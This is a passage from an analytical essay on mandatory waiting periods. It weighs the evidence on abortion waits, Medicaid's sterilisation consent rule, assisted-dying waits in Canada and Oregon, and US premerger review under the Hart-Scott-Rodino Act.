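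In a second paper, *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?*, Roberts, Belusa and Turok (2017) found that 74% of the women said the wait made no difference to their certainty, 17% said it made them more certain and 8% said it made them less certain. The information visit itself made 29% of the women more certain, often because they learned what the procedure involved or found the staff reassuring, and made 5% of them less certain. Among those who were highly conflicted at the start, 33% said that waiting made them less certain, compared with 4% of those with little conflict.

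These answers probably understate the women's doubt a little. The women answered after three weeks, when most had already had the abortion, and people tend to defend decisions they can't reverse. The researchers also lost contact with more than a third of the original group, who may have been less sure of their decision.

A later study compared people in states with and without these laws. According to ANSIRH, which ran the study, it recruited 750 people through advertisements shown when they searched online for abortion care, and surveyed them again four weeks later. The UCSF Bixby Center reports that living in a state with a waiting period or a two-visit rule was not associated with greater certainty. This counts against the claim that waits help undecided people settle their doubts, though people in different states may differ in many other ways.

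These results suggest that waiting leads a small number of people to change their decision, in both directions, and that the extra trip causes most of the fall in abortions under two-trip laws.

### When waiting has a deadline

A short delay in getting an abortion can have permanent consequences, as a hasty decision can. A woman who passes the legal time limit, or the limit at the only clinic she can reach, can no longer have the abortion. One of the 309 women in Utah passed her clinic's limit because of the 72-hour wait. Another, who had struggled to arrange money, childcare and travel, was 13 weeks pregnant by the time she could return and no longer felt comfortable with an abortion.

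Delay has drawbacks even for women who stay within the gestational limit. Abortion is safe early in pregnancy, and the risks rise as the weeks pass but remain small. Pills work best in the early weeks. Later, a woman may need a surgical procedure that costs more than twice as much.

The actual wait is often much longer than the statute requires. Under Utah's 72-hour requirement, women waited eight days on average. When asked why they had waited more than 72 hours, 48% mentioned the availability of appointments and 19% their own arrangements, while only 6% had wanted more time to think.

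Clinic timetables can turn a small change in the law into a large delay. Suppose a clinic performs abortions only on Thursday mornings, and a woman receives counselling on Monday afternoon. Under a 24-hour wait, she can return that Thursday. A 72-hour wait ends on Thursday afternoon, so she has to come back a week later, even though the law added only two days. With timetables like this, the cost of waiting in the accounting formula, c(T), rises in jumps, with the largest at the legal limit.

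A waiting period can even reduce the time a woman has to decide if she is close to the gestational limit. She has to book the counselling visit before she is ready so that the wait ends in time. Two women in Utah said they had made the first visit while still exploring their options. The law would serve such women better if the waiting period could start with a phone call.

A longer process is also harder to keep private, which matters most to women with violent partners. In the first Utah study, 9% reported violence from the man involved in the pregnancy, and 6% had to tell someone about the abortion to arrange the information visit. In a separate Utah survey that Lindo and Pineda-Torres cite, 33% of patients said they had told someone they wouldn't otherwise have told.

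### The law since 2022

In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the US Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. The ruling ended the undue burden test, so evidence that a waiting period blocks one woman in ten no longer helps to challenge it under the federal constitution. Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Dakota, Tennessee and Texas, all of which had adopted two-trip laws, have since banned nearly all abortions. Waiting periods there now affect only the few women who qualify for an exception.

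Where abortion remains legal, state law determines whether women must wait. Virginia repealed its waiting period in 2020. Voters in Michigan and Ohio added abortion rights to their state constitutions in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 judges in both states blocked the 24-hour waits. The studies above may be a poor guide to what a wait would do today, because many women now travel from states with bans, which makes a second visit more expensive. Others can get pills by post without visiting a clinic.

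France abolished its seven-day waiting period in 2016, and Spain abolished its three-day one in 2023. The Netherlands ended its five-day wait in January 2023 and now lets the doctor and the woman decide together how much time she needs. According to *Dimensions of decision difficulty in women's decision-making about abortion*, Dutch clinics already checked that each woman was certain and could not end the pregnancy while she still hesitated. The study cites estimates that 25 to 35% of abortion patients find the decision at least somewhat difficult.

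The Dutch approach doesn't make women who are sure wait, but it will miss some who would have used the extra time. In Utah, 24 women said that waiting had made them less certain. Based on the published percentages, about eight of them had been highly conflicted at the start and about nine had shown little conflict. A clinic would have had no obvious reason to ask those nine to wait. Utah's law gave them that time, but it also made roughly 200 other women with little conflict wait.

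## Waiting periods for sterilisation and assisted dying

A waiting period before sterilisation or assisted dying gives people a last chance to change their minds about a decision that is hard or impossible to reverse. It may also give them time away from a relative or doctor who is pressing them to agree. But many people who must wait are pregnant or dying, and for them, as for women seeking abortions, a short delay can mean they never get what they asked for.

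### The 30-day rule for Medicaid patients

By the 1970s, the US government was funding sterilisations that patients had not freely chosen. The Indian Health Service, a federal agency, sterilised Native American women without their knowledge or informed consent, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The ruling in *Relf v. Weinberger* barred federal funding of forced sterilisations, according to *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care*. Medicaid still uses consent rules from 1978.

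Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), federal Medicaid money can pay for a sterilisation only if the patient is at least 21, is mentally competent, and signed a consent form between 30 and 180 days earlier. The wait drops to 72 hours for emergency abdominal surgery or a premature birth, but for a premature birth the patient must have signed at least 30 days before the due date. Patients cannot give consent during labour, while seeking an abortion, or under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

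Before the patient signs, someone must explain aloud what the operation involves, that it is permanent and which temporary methods could replace it. They must also say that the patient will not lose any federal benefits by refusing, which suggests officials worried that patients would be pressured with that threat. The 30-day wait therefore starts only once the patient has this information, as Imas and colleagues' experiments suggest it should.

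Many women want to be sterilised in hospital straight after giving birth. For a birth at 40 weeks, a Medicaid patient has to sign the consent form between about week 14 and week 36 of pregnancy. If she signs in week 37 and gives birth on time, she has to come back later for the operation. Privately insured patients face no federal wait and can typically decide on the same day, according to The Hospitalist.

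### How often the rule stops the operation

*Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that between 30 and 50% of patients who want sterilisation after childbirth leave hospital without it, and that several studies found the most common reason was the lack of a valid Medicaid consent form. Other reasons include medical problems, a shortage of operating theatres, and patients' requests to postpone the operation.

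*Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (2023) is the largest comparison by insurance, covering 3,013 patients in four states who planned to be sterilised. Before leaving hospital, 53% of Medicaid patients had the operation, compared with 71% of privately insured patients. After adjustment for age, type of delivery, prenatal care and other differences, privately insured patients' odds of having it were 1.48 times those of Medicaid patients. A year after the birth, their odds were still 1.36 times as high, so later operations closed little of the gap.

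Of the 980 Medicaid patients who left without the operation, 42% had a valid form, so something else stopped them. If everyone who had the operation had a valid form, as Medicaid payment requires, then about 73% of Medicaid patients with valid forms had the operation (1,096 of 1,510). The share among private patients is almost the same, which suggests that the form could account for nearly the whole gap between the two groups. But patients who complete the paperwork in time may be more determined, or see their doctors more often, than other patients.

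Schwartz (2019), in *Insurance status a barrier to desired sterilization*, reports a similar gap among women who had caesareans, again mostly because of missing forms. These women were already in an operating theatre, so a lack of theatre space is unlikely to explain the gap.

When a form is missing, the patient may have signed too late, the hospital may have lost it, or she may never have signed because she was unsure, so the wait itself was not always the obstacle. Bullington and Arora (2022), in *Fulfillment of Desired Postpartum Permanent Contraception*, add that racial disparities persist among women with the same type of insurance, so the rule can't be the only cause of unequal access.

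West Virginia provides the closest thing to a test of the wait. In July 2020 it became the first state to use its own money for sterilisations that did not meet the federal waiting period. Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues (2025), in *Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception*, compared 423 patients at one hospital before and after the change. Among Medicaid patients, the share who had the operation before discharge hardly moved, from 55.0% in 2019 to 54.9% in 2021. Among other patients it fell from 73.3% to 68.3%. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore a gain for Medicaid patients of

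(54.9 − 55.0) − (68.3 − 73.3) = 4.9 percentage points

That gain is far from statistically significant. The published confidence intervals imply that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 24. The estimate also depends on the assumption that Medicaid patients would otherwise have had the same decline as everyone else. The study is too small to show whether removing the wait helps, but it suggests that removing it is not enough, since nearly half of Medicaid patients still left without the operation.

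### Pregnancies after an unfulfilled request

Borrero, Zite and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Policy on Sterilization*, argue that Medicaid's sterilisation rule fails to protect vulnerable women and restricts their choices. According to Medical Xpress (2014), they estimate that about 62,000 sterilisation requests a year go unfulfilled, and that these women later have roughly 19,000 unintended births and 10,000 abortions, which cost the public $215 million.

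These figures imply that at least 47% of the women became pregnant within a year, which may be too high. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients in which 17% became pregnant over 27 months. At that rate, 62,000 unfulfilled requests would lead to about 10,500 pregnancies. High-risk patients may have had more help with other contraception, so the true number could be well above 10,500, but the estimate of 29,000 is uncertain. Even 10,500 pregnancies would be a large harm from a rule meant to protect women's control over whether they have children.

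### Regret and coercion

There is much less evidence on the benefits of waiting periods. Some patients who plan to be sterilised after childbirth later ask to postpone the operation, but that doesn't show how many would have regretted going ahead. Testing whether the wait prevents regret would require comparing later regret among Medicaid and privately insured patients of the same age.

Prevented coercion is even harder to count. In an article published by ArcaMax, researchers who tracked national sterilisation rates report that the share of women who had been sterilised rose from about 5% in 1970 to about 13% in 1975. The rise paused briefly after *Relf* and the new consent rules, then continued. By 1990, nearly one in four married women of childbearing age had been sterilised. The pause could reflect fewer coerced operations, wanted operations blocked by paperwork, or both.

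The hospital studies have the same weakness. If a doctor pressures a patient into agreeing to sterilisation and she never signs the form, hers counts as an unfulfilled request. Critics use such requests to measure the harm the rule does, even though in her case the rule protected her.

Pressure on patients to be sterilised remains a concern. Roth and Ainsworth (2015) cite a count of 132 sterilisations in California's women's prisons, and Borrero and colleagues accept that vulnerable women still need protection. However, the federal rule already bars federal funding for sterilising prisoners, so the California cases are better evidence of what can happen outside the rule than of whether a 30-day wait works. *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) proposes monitoring who is sterilised, why, and how good their counselling was. Unlike the date on a consent form, this monitoring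 could reveal that a hospital is pressuring patients.

There is also a reasonable case for applying the rule only to Medicaid patients. Public programmes paid for many of the abuses, and an official who wants to save on welfare has a motive to promote sterilisation that a private insurer lacks. But poorer women must then wait a month for an operation that richer women can have immediately. An essay described in The Hastings Center's *After Roe* calls the wait "clinically and ethically unjustifiable" and says it does little to ensure good counselling.

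Banning consent during labour and requiring an explanation probably protect women from pressure more than the later weeks of the wait do. Officials already accept a 72-hour wait for premature births. Extending it to everyone would still keep the decision out of the delivery room, and would let women sign until a few days before the birth.

### Waits for assisted dying

Canada legalised medical assistance in dying in 2016 and required at least ten days between a patient's written request and their death. Two assessors could shorten the wait if the patient was about to die or lose the capacity to decide, according to *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients’ loss of decision-making capacity*. In 2021 Parliament dropped the ten-day wait for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. It also opened the procedure to people who are not close to death, but required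 that their assessment take at least 90 days.

Oregon's law has required two spoken requests 15 days apart and a written request before two witnesses. Since 2020, patients expected to live fewer than 15 days after their first request have been exempt from the wait. California cut its 15-day wait to 48 hours in 2022, and Washington cut its wait to seven days, according to *Assisted Suicide States Safeguards*, published by the US Catholic bishops' conference, which opposes these laws. Spain still requires two requests 15 days apart (*Todo fue muy rápido y muy lento, a la vez*).

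Canadian practitioners mostly welcomed the end of the ten-day wait. In *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law*, they say that patients had thought about the decision at length before making a written request and that the wait often just prolonged their suffering. One recalled waiving it "so many times". But these practitioners chose to provide assisted deaths, and they can't know which patients would have changed their minds with more time.

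One practitioner preferred to keep the wait because it gave families time to come to terms with the decision. Patients and relatives interviewed for *How can we improve the experiences of patients and families* used the wait to settle their affairs and reflect, though some had begun doing so before the written request. These are real benefits, but patients who want the time can take it even if the law doesn't require it.

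### Deaths and withdrawals before an assisted death

The most detailed figures come from Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), which covers requests resolved in 2024.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received an assisted death | 16,499 | 73% |
| Died of another cause first | 4,017 | 18% |
| Assessed as ineligible | 1,327 | 6% |
| Withdrew the request | 692 | 3% |

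The 4,017 deaths show how little time many applicants have, but they don't measure the effect of the old rule, because nearly all of these people faced no fixed ten-day wait. In 752 cases, the person died before both assessments were complete, a median of seven days after the request. Another 353 people had asked or been referred too late and died after a median of four days. Practitioners also reported 107 people who lost the capacity to consent without having arranged a waiver of final consent. A compulsory wait would increase these numbers, but the national totals don't show by how much.

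The most common reason for withdrawing was accepting another way to relieve suffering (315 people). Another 196 people decided against assisted dying after learning more about it. These people seem to have deliberated, and most applicants had no fixed wait. Sixty-eight people withdrew immediately before the procedure, so asking for consent again at the end lets a few people withdraw who had not done so during any earlier pause.

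People who were not close to death withdrew 9% of their requests, compared with 2% for people who were close to death. The longer assessment may have caused part of this difference, but people who are not close to death also have more treatments left to try and are less likely to die before they can withdraw.

Oregon's figures start later in the process, with people who have already received a prescription. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) therefore does not count applicants who died, lost capacity or changed their minds during the 15-day waiting period. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, 358 used them, 100 died without using them, and the outcome for the other 179 was unknown.

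### What the figures cannot show about changed minds

A person who never uses a prescription may have changed their mind, died sooner than expected, or wanted it only for reassurance. In Canada, 1,661 people who asked for an assisted death but died of another cause had never chosen a date, and they lived for a median of 45 days after asking. Health Canada suggests that problems in the health system may explain some of these cases, but also cites research in which approval relieved patients' distress about losing control. The share who stopped wanting an assisted death could therefore be well above the 3% who formally withdrew.

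Regret can't be measured among people who have had an assisted death. The best available test would compare withdrawn requests among dying Canadians before and after their ten-day waiting period ended in 2021. But new reporting rules took effect in 2023, and Health Canada has since changed how it assigns withdrawals to years, so the published figures can't support that comparison. The *Medical Aid-in-Dying Utilization Report*, published by Compassion & Choices, a group that supports assisted dying, notes that use has risen in states that shortened their waits. Those states also widened eligibility or let more professionals take part, so shorter waits may not explain the increase. Even if they do, higher use could mean either that fewer people died while waiting or that fewer reconsidered.

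### Pressure from others and the case for keeping the waits

Supporters of the waits argue that a dying person depends on others and may ask for death to please them. In Oregon, 40% of the people who died under the law in 2025 had worried about being a burden on family or caregivers. A second request on another day gives a doctor a chance to see the patient alone, and the patient a chance to say no without starting an argument. In *Opening statement*, Jeanne (2023), speaking for Oregon's health authority, describes the state's procedure as a safeguard against abuse. He adds that most participants had some college education and only 5% reported concerns about the cost of treatment. These figures offer some reassurance that poverty isn't driving requests, but they don't measure pressure within families.

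Depression is another reason for caution. Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008), in *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians’ aid in dying*, found that 15 of 58 Oregonians who had sought an assisted death met the criteria for depression, including 3 of the 18 who received a prescription. Treating depression may lift the wish to die, but treatment usually takes longer than 15 days, so the wait helps mainly if a doctor uses it to look for depression. Of the patients who qualified under Oregon's law in 2025, doctors referred only two for a psychological or psychiatric evaluation.

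A relative who is pressuring the patient can continue throughout the wait, as a fraudster can during a payment hold, so someone has to investigate whether the request is voluntary. In 2024, Canadian assessors rejected 45 requests that they judged involuntary, and they may have missed others. Pressure can also lead people to withdraw a request, and 55 people did so at least partly because someone important to them did not support the decision.

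The value of a waiting period also depends on how long the person would otherwise live. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a ten-day wait stops five who would have died against their settled wishes. If each of the five has three months left, the wait saves 450 days of life they wanted and imposes up to 9,950 days of waiting on the other 995 people. If each of the five has 20 years left, the same wait saves 36,500 days. This supports Canada's choice to keep a long assessment only for people who are not close to death.

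Many supporters of a universal wait would reject that calculation because they think hurrying someone into an unwanted death is a grave wrong, even if the person had only a week to live, and that ten more days of suffering, however hard, is not comparable. They can also point out that legislators offered the waits as a condition of legalisation and then weakened them, a complaint the USCCB makes about Washington. Opponents answer that forcing someone to suffer for ten days against their settled wish is also a grave wrong, and happens to far more people.

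Exemptions reduce that harm while keeping the wait for other patients. In 2025 Oregon granted them to 193 people, 30% of those who received prescriptions. But a short life expectancy does not show that a patient is sure or free from pressure, so some people who may need the pause do not get it. Doctors' predictions are also uncertain, and 6% of those who died under the law in 2025 had outlived their six-month prognosis. Exemptions would be safer if a second doctor first had to speak to the patient alone, which could happen within a day.

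## Waiting periods before company mergers

A merger waiting period exists only to give an authority time to examine the deal. Nobody expects the companies to reconsider, whereas the wait before an assisted death lets the patient reconsider as well as letting a doctor look for pressure or depression. The value of a merger waiting period depends on officials stopping harmful mergers that they would otherwise miss or catch too late, or on companies expecting them to. Companies with harmless deals also have to file and wait.

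### Mergers before 1976

US law already banned mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but companies could usually complete one without telling the government first. According to Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, rivals merged quietly in what were called "midnight mergers", hoping their businesses would be too entwined to separate by the time officials found out. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that officials had to learn about mergers from the press, so they could easily miss one that the *Wall Street Journal* had not reported.

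Even when officials knew about a merger, they often couldn't undo it. In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas, the only company supplying California with gas from other states, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had been trying to enter that market. The Justice Department sued within months. The Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1964 and ordered the companies to separate without delay, but El Paso kept the acquired business until 1974.

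Elzinga (1967), in *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases*, criticised the government for accepting weak remedies. It often settled for a "marketing order", which restricted how the merged company could sell its products, instead of splitting the company up. He found these orders ineffective, costly or difficult to enforce. He discussed three improvements: making it easier to break up merged companies, stopping harmful mergers before completion, and requiring companies to give notice of their plans. He returned to the problem in *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (1969).

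Congress adopted the second and third ideas in the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976. The Act did not change which mergers are illegal.

### How the review works

Two agencies share the work: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes the procedure:

1. The companies check whether their deal is large enough to report. The basic threshold rose to $126.4 million in February 2025 and is now about $134 million. Some larger deals are also exempt, depending on the size of the companies or the type of deal.
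2. The buyer and the seller usually both file a form with the two agencies.
3. They wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash for their shares or buying from a bankrupt company. They can ask the agencies to end the wait early.
4. If one of the agencies needs more information, it sends a "second request" before the wait ends. The companies must then provide the documents and wait up to another 30 days (10 for a cash offer or bankruptcy sale).
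5. When the time is up, the companies can complete the deal unless the agency has taken action to stop it.

The agencies usually need a court order to stop a deal against the companies' wishes. An extended review can last much longer than 60 days, because the second 30-day period doesn't start until the companies have supplied the requested documents.

Companies that break the rules face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. The penalty also applies to "gun jumping", in which the buyer starts running the other business before the wait is over. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million over allegations that EP Energy had let its buyers control important parts of its daily operations before their $1.4 billion deal closed.

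In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies had the power to send a second request in 1,944 of them.

| Stage | Deals | Share of the 1,944 |
|---|---|---|
| One agency opened an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Agency sent a second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Agency took action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

The last row is approximate because some of these companies may have filed the year before. The agencies also acted against two deals that companies had not reported. Of the 18 actions in total, five were lawsuits, five were settlements, four led the companies to abandon the deal, and four led them to restructure it.

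### What happened when small deals became exempt

In 2000 Congress voted to raise the reporting threshold for mergers from $10–15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to measure the effect of the review by comparing deals that no longer had to be reported with larger deals that still did. The yearly averages below come from his *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

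| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt deals: mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Larger deals: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Larger deals: mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |

The agencies investigated about 7.5% of the smaller mergers before the change and 0.8% afterwards. For larger deals the share stayed at just under a fifth. The agencies could still challenge an exempt merger, but they rarely investigated one. The figure of 12 investigations is rough, because Wollmann could see only the Justice Department's investigations of unreported deals and doubled that number to allow for the FTC's.

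Wollmann then tested whether companies had changed their behaviour. Mergers between companies in the same industry are more likely to harm competition than other mergers, so if companies had been avoiding scrutiny, these mergers should have become more common once deals were exempt. He compared the change in the number of same-industry mergers with the change in other mergers among newly exempt deals, then subtracted the same difference among larger deals. He estimated 324 extra same-industry mergers a year.

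That number is probably too high because it comes from comparing changes in the number of deals, which can be misleading when merger activity falls overall, as it did here. Suppose there are 600 competitor mergers and 1,500 others, and both fall by a quarter. Competitor mergers fall by 150 and the others by 375, so the method counts 225 "extra" competitor mergers even though their share of the total is unchanged. Subtracting the difference among larger deals removes only part of this error.

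Wollmann's percentage estimates avoid the problem. In two checks, one excluding deals above $150 million and the other excluding the software industry, there were about 21% and 25% more competitor mergers than expected from the comparison groups. His data contain about 570 newly exempt competitor mergers a year, so this amounts to roughly 100 extra mergers a year. The actual number of competitor mergers may not have risen, however. Newly exempt mergers as a whole fell by a quarter, and competitor mergers probably fell by less.

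### The objection that review rarely stops anything

Companies don't propose mergers they expect the agencies to stop, so the waiting period may prevent more mergers than the agencies act against. It may therefore be useful even if the agencies act against fewer than one reported deal in 100 and the wait burdens the other 99.

Wollmann's figures support this reply. Before 2001, companies abandoned an average of 13 mergers a year, of all sizes, because of an actual or threatened challenge. Even if all 13 had been small deals between competitors, allowing them would explain only 13 of the 100 extra mergers a year. Most of the increase must therefore have come from deals that companies did not propose when they had to report them.

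Deterrence is more plausible for merger waiting periods than for the right to cancel a purchase. A pushy seller loses sales only if many customers make the effort to cancel, but a trained official reads every merger filing, so companies can expect the agency to notice a deal that would clearly create a monopoly.

In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objects that the extra mergers in Wollmann's study may not have been harmful. Two competitors might merge to share a warehouse or replace an inefficient manager, and their customers could gain. A review can deter these deals too, since competitors are the companies most likely to receive a second request and pay lawyers for months to answer it. The 2001 change shows that scrutiny deters companies from proposing mergers, but researchers have to look at what happened to customers to find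 out whether the deterred mergers were harmful ones.

### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann later studied American dialysis clinics, which treat people whose kidneys have failed. Patients need several sessions a week, so they use a clinic near home, and a merger of two small clinics can leave a town with no alternative. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans and some others, largely sets the price, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality.

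About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only around half of these changes had to be reported. For each one, Wollmann calculated how much it would raise the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. The increase is

ΔHHI = 2 × (buyer's market share) × (seller's market share)

with the shares in per cent. If a market has ten clinics of equal size, a merger of two raises the index by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If it has three, the increase is about 2,200.

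The FTC made companies sell clinics in up to about 90% of reported purchases that would have created highly concentrated markets. For purchases exempt from reporting, the rate stayed close to zero, even where the buyer gained a monopoly. Wollmann estimates that exemption cuts the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%, other things being equal.

Patients did worse after exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration. The share who survived fell from 86% to 84%, which means that deaths rose by about a seventh, from 14 to 16 per 100 patients. The share who went into hospital rose from 64% to 68%. Both measures allow for how ill the patients were. Outcomes had been stable before the purchases, which makes it less likely that buyers were choosing clinics already in decline.

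This is much better evidence of harm than a count of mergers. It is also consistent with an earlier study of mergers between national dialysis chains, which were large enough to be reported. That study found no link between concentration and quality, as we would expect if the FTC had already made the chains sell the clinics that would have given them too much local market power.

Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits over the period and cost the agencies $10 million. The true cost would be higher because he leaves out what companies spend on filing. But even if each of the about 2,000 exempt purchases had needed its own filing at $45,000, the official fee for small deals in 2001, that would add $90 million, or about 4% of the benefit.

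The $2.1 billion estimate is less certain than the fall in survival. It comes from a model of how patients choose clinics and how owners respond, and it assumes that the agencies would have policed small deals as strictly as large ones. Wollmann expects the benefits to exceed the costs in many other industries. That is plausible for other local services, such as hospitals and vets, but few businesses affect their customers' survival.

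### Deals kept below the threshold

Deals above a certain value trigger a review, which gives companies a reason to make a deal look smaller. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found about 40% more deals than expected just below that threshold. These deals also tended to have contract terms that made it easier to assign them a low value.

Such a count needs care because negotiators like round numbers, and Congress chose a round number for the threshold. Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million, compared with ten or fewer in each of the narrow price bands on either side, but many of these deals could have been worth $50 million without any manipulation. Since 2005 the FTC has adjusted the threshold every year in line with the size of the economy, which usually makes it less round and easier to study.

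The 2025 filings also look odd near the threshold. Companies reported only 61 deals worth less than $150 million but 286 worth between $150 million and $200 million. The first range is about half as wide, but smaller deals are normally more common, so one would expect more than 61. Companies may be keeping deals just below the threshold, although the figures could also have other causes, such as a preference for a price of exactly $150 million.

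Share prices provide some evidence about who gains from avoiding a review. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds that both buyers and their competitors earn higher share returns from deals that escape notification than from deals that don't. If a merger only made the buyer more efficient, its competitors should lose business. Their gain suggests that everyone in the industry can charge more. But investors may also bid up competitors' shares because they expect another takeover, so this evidence is weaker than data on prices or quality.

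Deliberately structuring a deal to avoid the review is illegal. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* describes Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JC Medical, which was testing a replacement heart valve. Edwards paid $115 million plus about $1.8 million in later payments, just below the $119.5 million threshold at the time. It also agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech, and the government alleged that some of this investment was really part of the price.

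The next day, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, the only other company with such a valve in US clinical trials, for $945 million. That deal was large enough to report, and the FTC persuaded a court to block it. In November 2026, Edwards and Genesis accepted a combined penalty of $12 million over the first deal, the largest ever for failing to file, though they deny breaking the law. The case illustrates the risk of applying the threshold to each deal separately, since a company can buy one competitor without notifying the agencies, who may learn that it is buying up competitors only when it tries to buy the next.

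Companies can also avoid a review without changing the price. National Law Review reports that some, especially in artificial intelligence, are experimenting with licensing agreements, alliances and deals to hire another company's staff without buying the company. These substitutes give them some of the benefits of a merger without a review.

### Whether notice or the wait does the work

The 2001 exemption ended both the duty to notify the agencies of a merger and the duty to wait, so Wollmann's comparison measures their combined effect. He concludes that a lack of timely information is the main limit on enforcement.

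Companies appear to withhold details of some exempt mergers to avoid attention from the authorities. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann notes that many law firms warn clients that publicity can alert the authorities. After 2001, mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to mergers with published prices. Companies would have little reason to hide the terms if officials already knew about the deal or could do nothing once it was complete.

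Wollmann's first study left out deals with undisclosed prices, about 60% of the total. In *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, Barrios and Wollmann (2022) developed a way to estimate these prices from companies' annual accounts. If a company reports spending $60 million on two acquisitions and has announced one at $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the undisclosed prices were between about $10 million and $100 million, so the old rules would have required a filing for many of these deals.

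The government knew about the El Paso merger in 1957 and sued the same year, but it took 17 years to separate the companies. A rule that only required notice on the day the merger was completed would therefore have changed nothing. A waiting period without notice would not work either, because officials would not know there was a merger to examine.

Prompt notice and a waiting period work best together, but their relative importance probably depends on the business. Two dialysis clinics with separate buildings and staff may be fairly easy to split again after a merger, so prompt notice might provide most of the benefit. The wait matters more for two software companies, because a court can't restore the competitor that existed before once they have combined their code and dismissed half of their engineers.

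Researchers may soon be able to test how much a waiting period adds to a notice requirement. California, Oregon, New York, Illinois and other states have their own notification rules for healthcare deals. If some of these rules require only notice while others also impose a wait, researchers could compare the two groups. For a fair comparison, the states would need similar enforcement budgets, since neither kind of rule works unless regulators read the filings.

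### What the wait costs harmless deals

In 2025 nearly 98% of deals passed without a second request. Most of the companies involved still had to wait the full 30 days. The agencies had presumably decided much earlier that many of these deals were harmless, so the rest of the wait protected nobody in those cases.

The agencies can avoid this waste by ending the wait early, but they almost stopped doing so for several years. They granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests to end the wait early (73%) in 2019, 8 of 2,983 (0.3%) from 2022 to 2024, and 265 of 911 (29%) in 2025.

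A month's delay harms some companies more than others. A large company may need the time anyway to arrange finance or hold a shareholder vote, while a struggling company may lose customers and staff as it waits for a buyer's money. Suppose, purely for illustration, that filing and waiting cost an average of $1 million per deal. The total for the 1,944 deals would be $1.94 billion a year, so the 16 actions against reported deals would have to prevent an average of about $120 million of harm each to cover it. The required average is lower, perhaps much lower, because the rules also deter companies from proposing some harmful mergers.

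A long delay can also end a harmless deal, for instance if a lender withdraws or share prices fall. This risk is greatest after a second request. An undated FTC tally of 90 merger investigations lists 38 that ended in a restructured deal, 23 that the agency cleared, 19 that the companies abandoned, 3 that went to court and 7 still open. Companies probably abandoned some of the 19 deals because the merger was illegal and others because of the delay, but the tally doesn't separate them.

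Outsiders can seldom tell what an extended merger review found. Antitrust agencies began an average of more than 52 such reviews a year between 2021 and 2024, according to the *Agency Time Report* (2026) by the law firm Akin. They reported only 17 enforcement actions in 2024, and published statements about a fraction of the reviews that closed in 2025.

The years without early termination would be a good test of whether delay stops harmless mergers. Those deals had to wait longer, while the duty to notify and the law on illegal mergers stayed the same. If delay does stop them, companies should have abandoned a larger share of the mergers that never received a second request. Researchers would have to allow for rising interest rates, which also made some deals collapse in those years.

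### The dispute over the filing form

A short wait works better if officials have the relevant information from the first day. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form that asked for more about the deal, the ownership of the companies and the markets they compete in. National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026) reports that, by the FTC's own account, the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing.

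Companies seem to have hurried to file before the new form took effect on 10 February 2025. They reported 213 deals that month and only 75 in March, compared with 139 and 123 in the same months of 2024. Many of the February filings probably came in the first days of the month. Some Chinese couples similarly hurried to divorce before the cooling-off rule began.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. On 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the form because the FTC had not shown that the extra information was "necessary and appropriate" for finding illegal mergers. The FTC replied that the judge had wrongly demanded proof that the new form would have stopped an actual harmful merger, as WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) reports.

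The FTC has a point, since officials can't easily name a merger they missed for lack of information. But the judge's question is reasonable because every company that files has to pay to complete the longer form. The agencies could test the form by taking past mergers that later raised prices, adding the information it would have supplied, and asking staff who don't know the outcomes which deals they would investigate. If the longer form didn't help staff identify the harmful mergers, it would be hard to justify.

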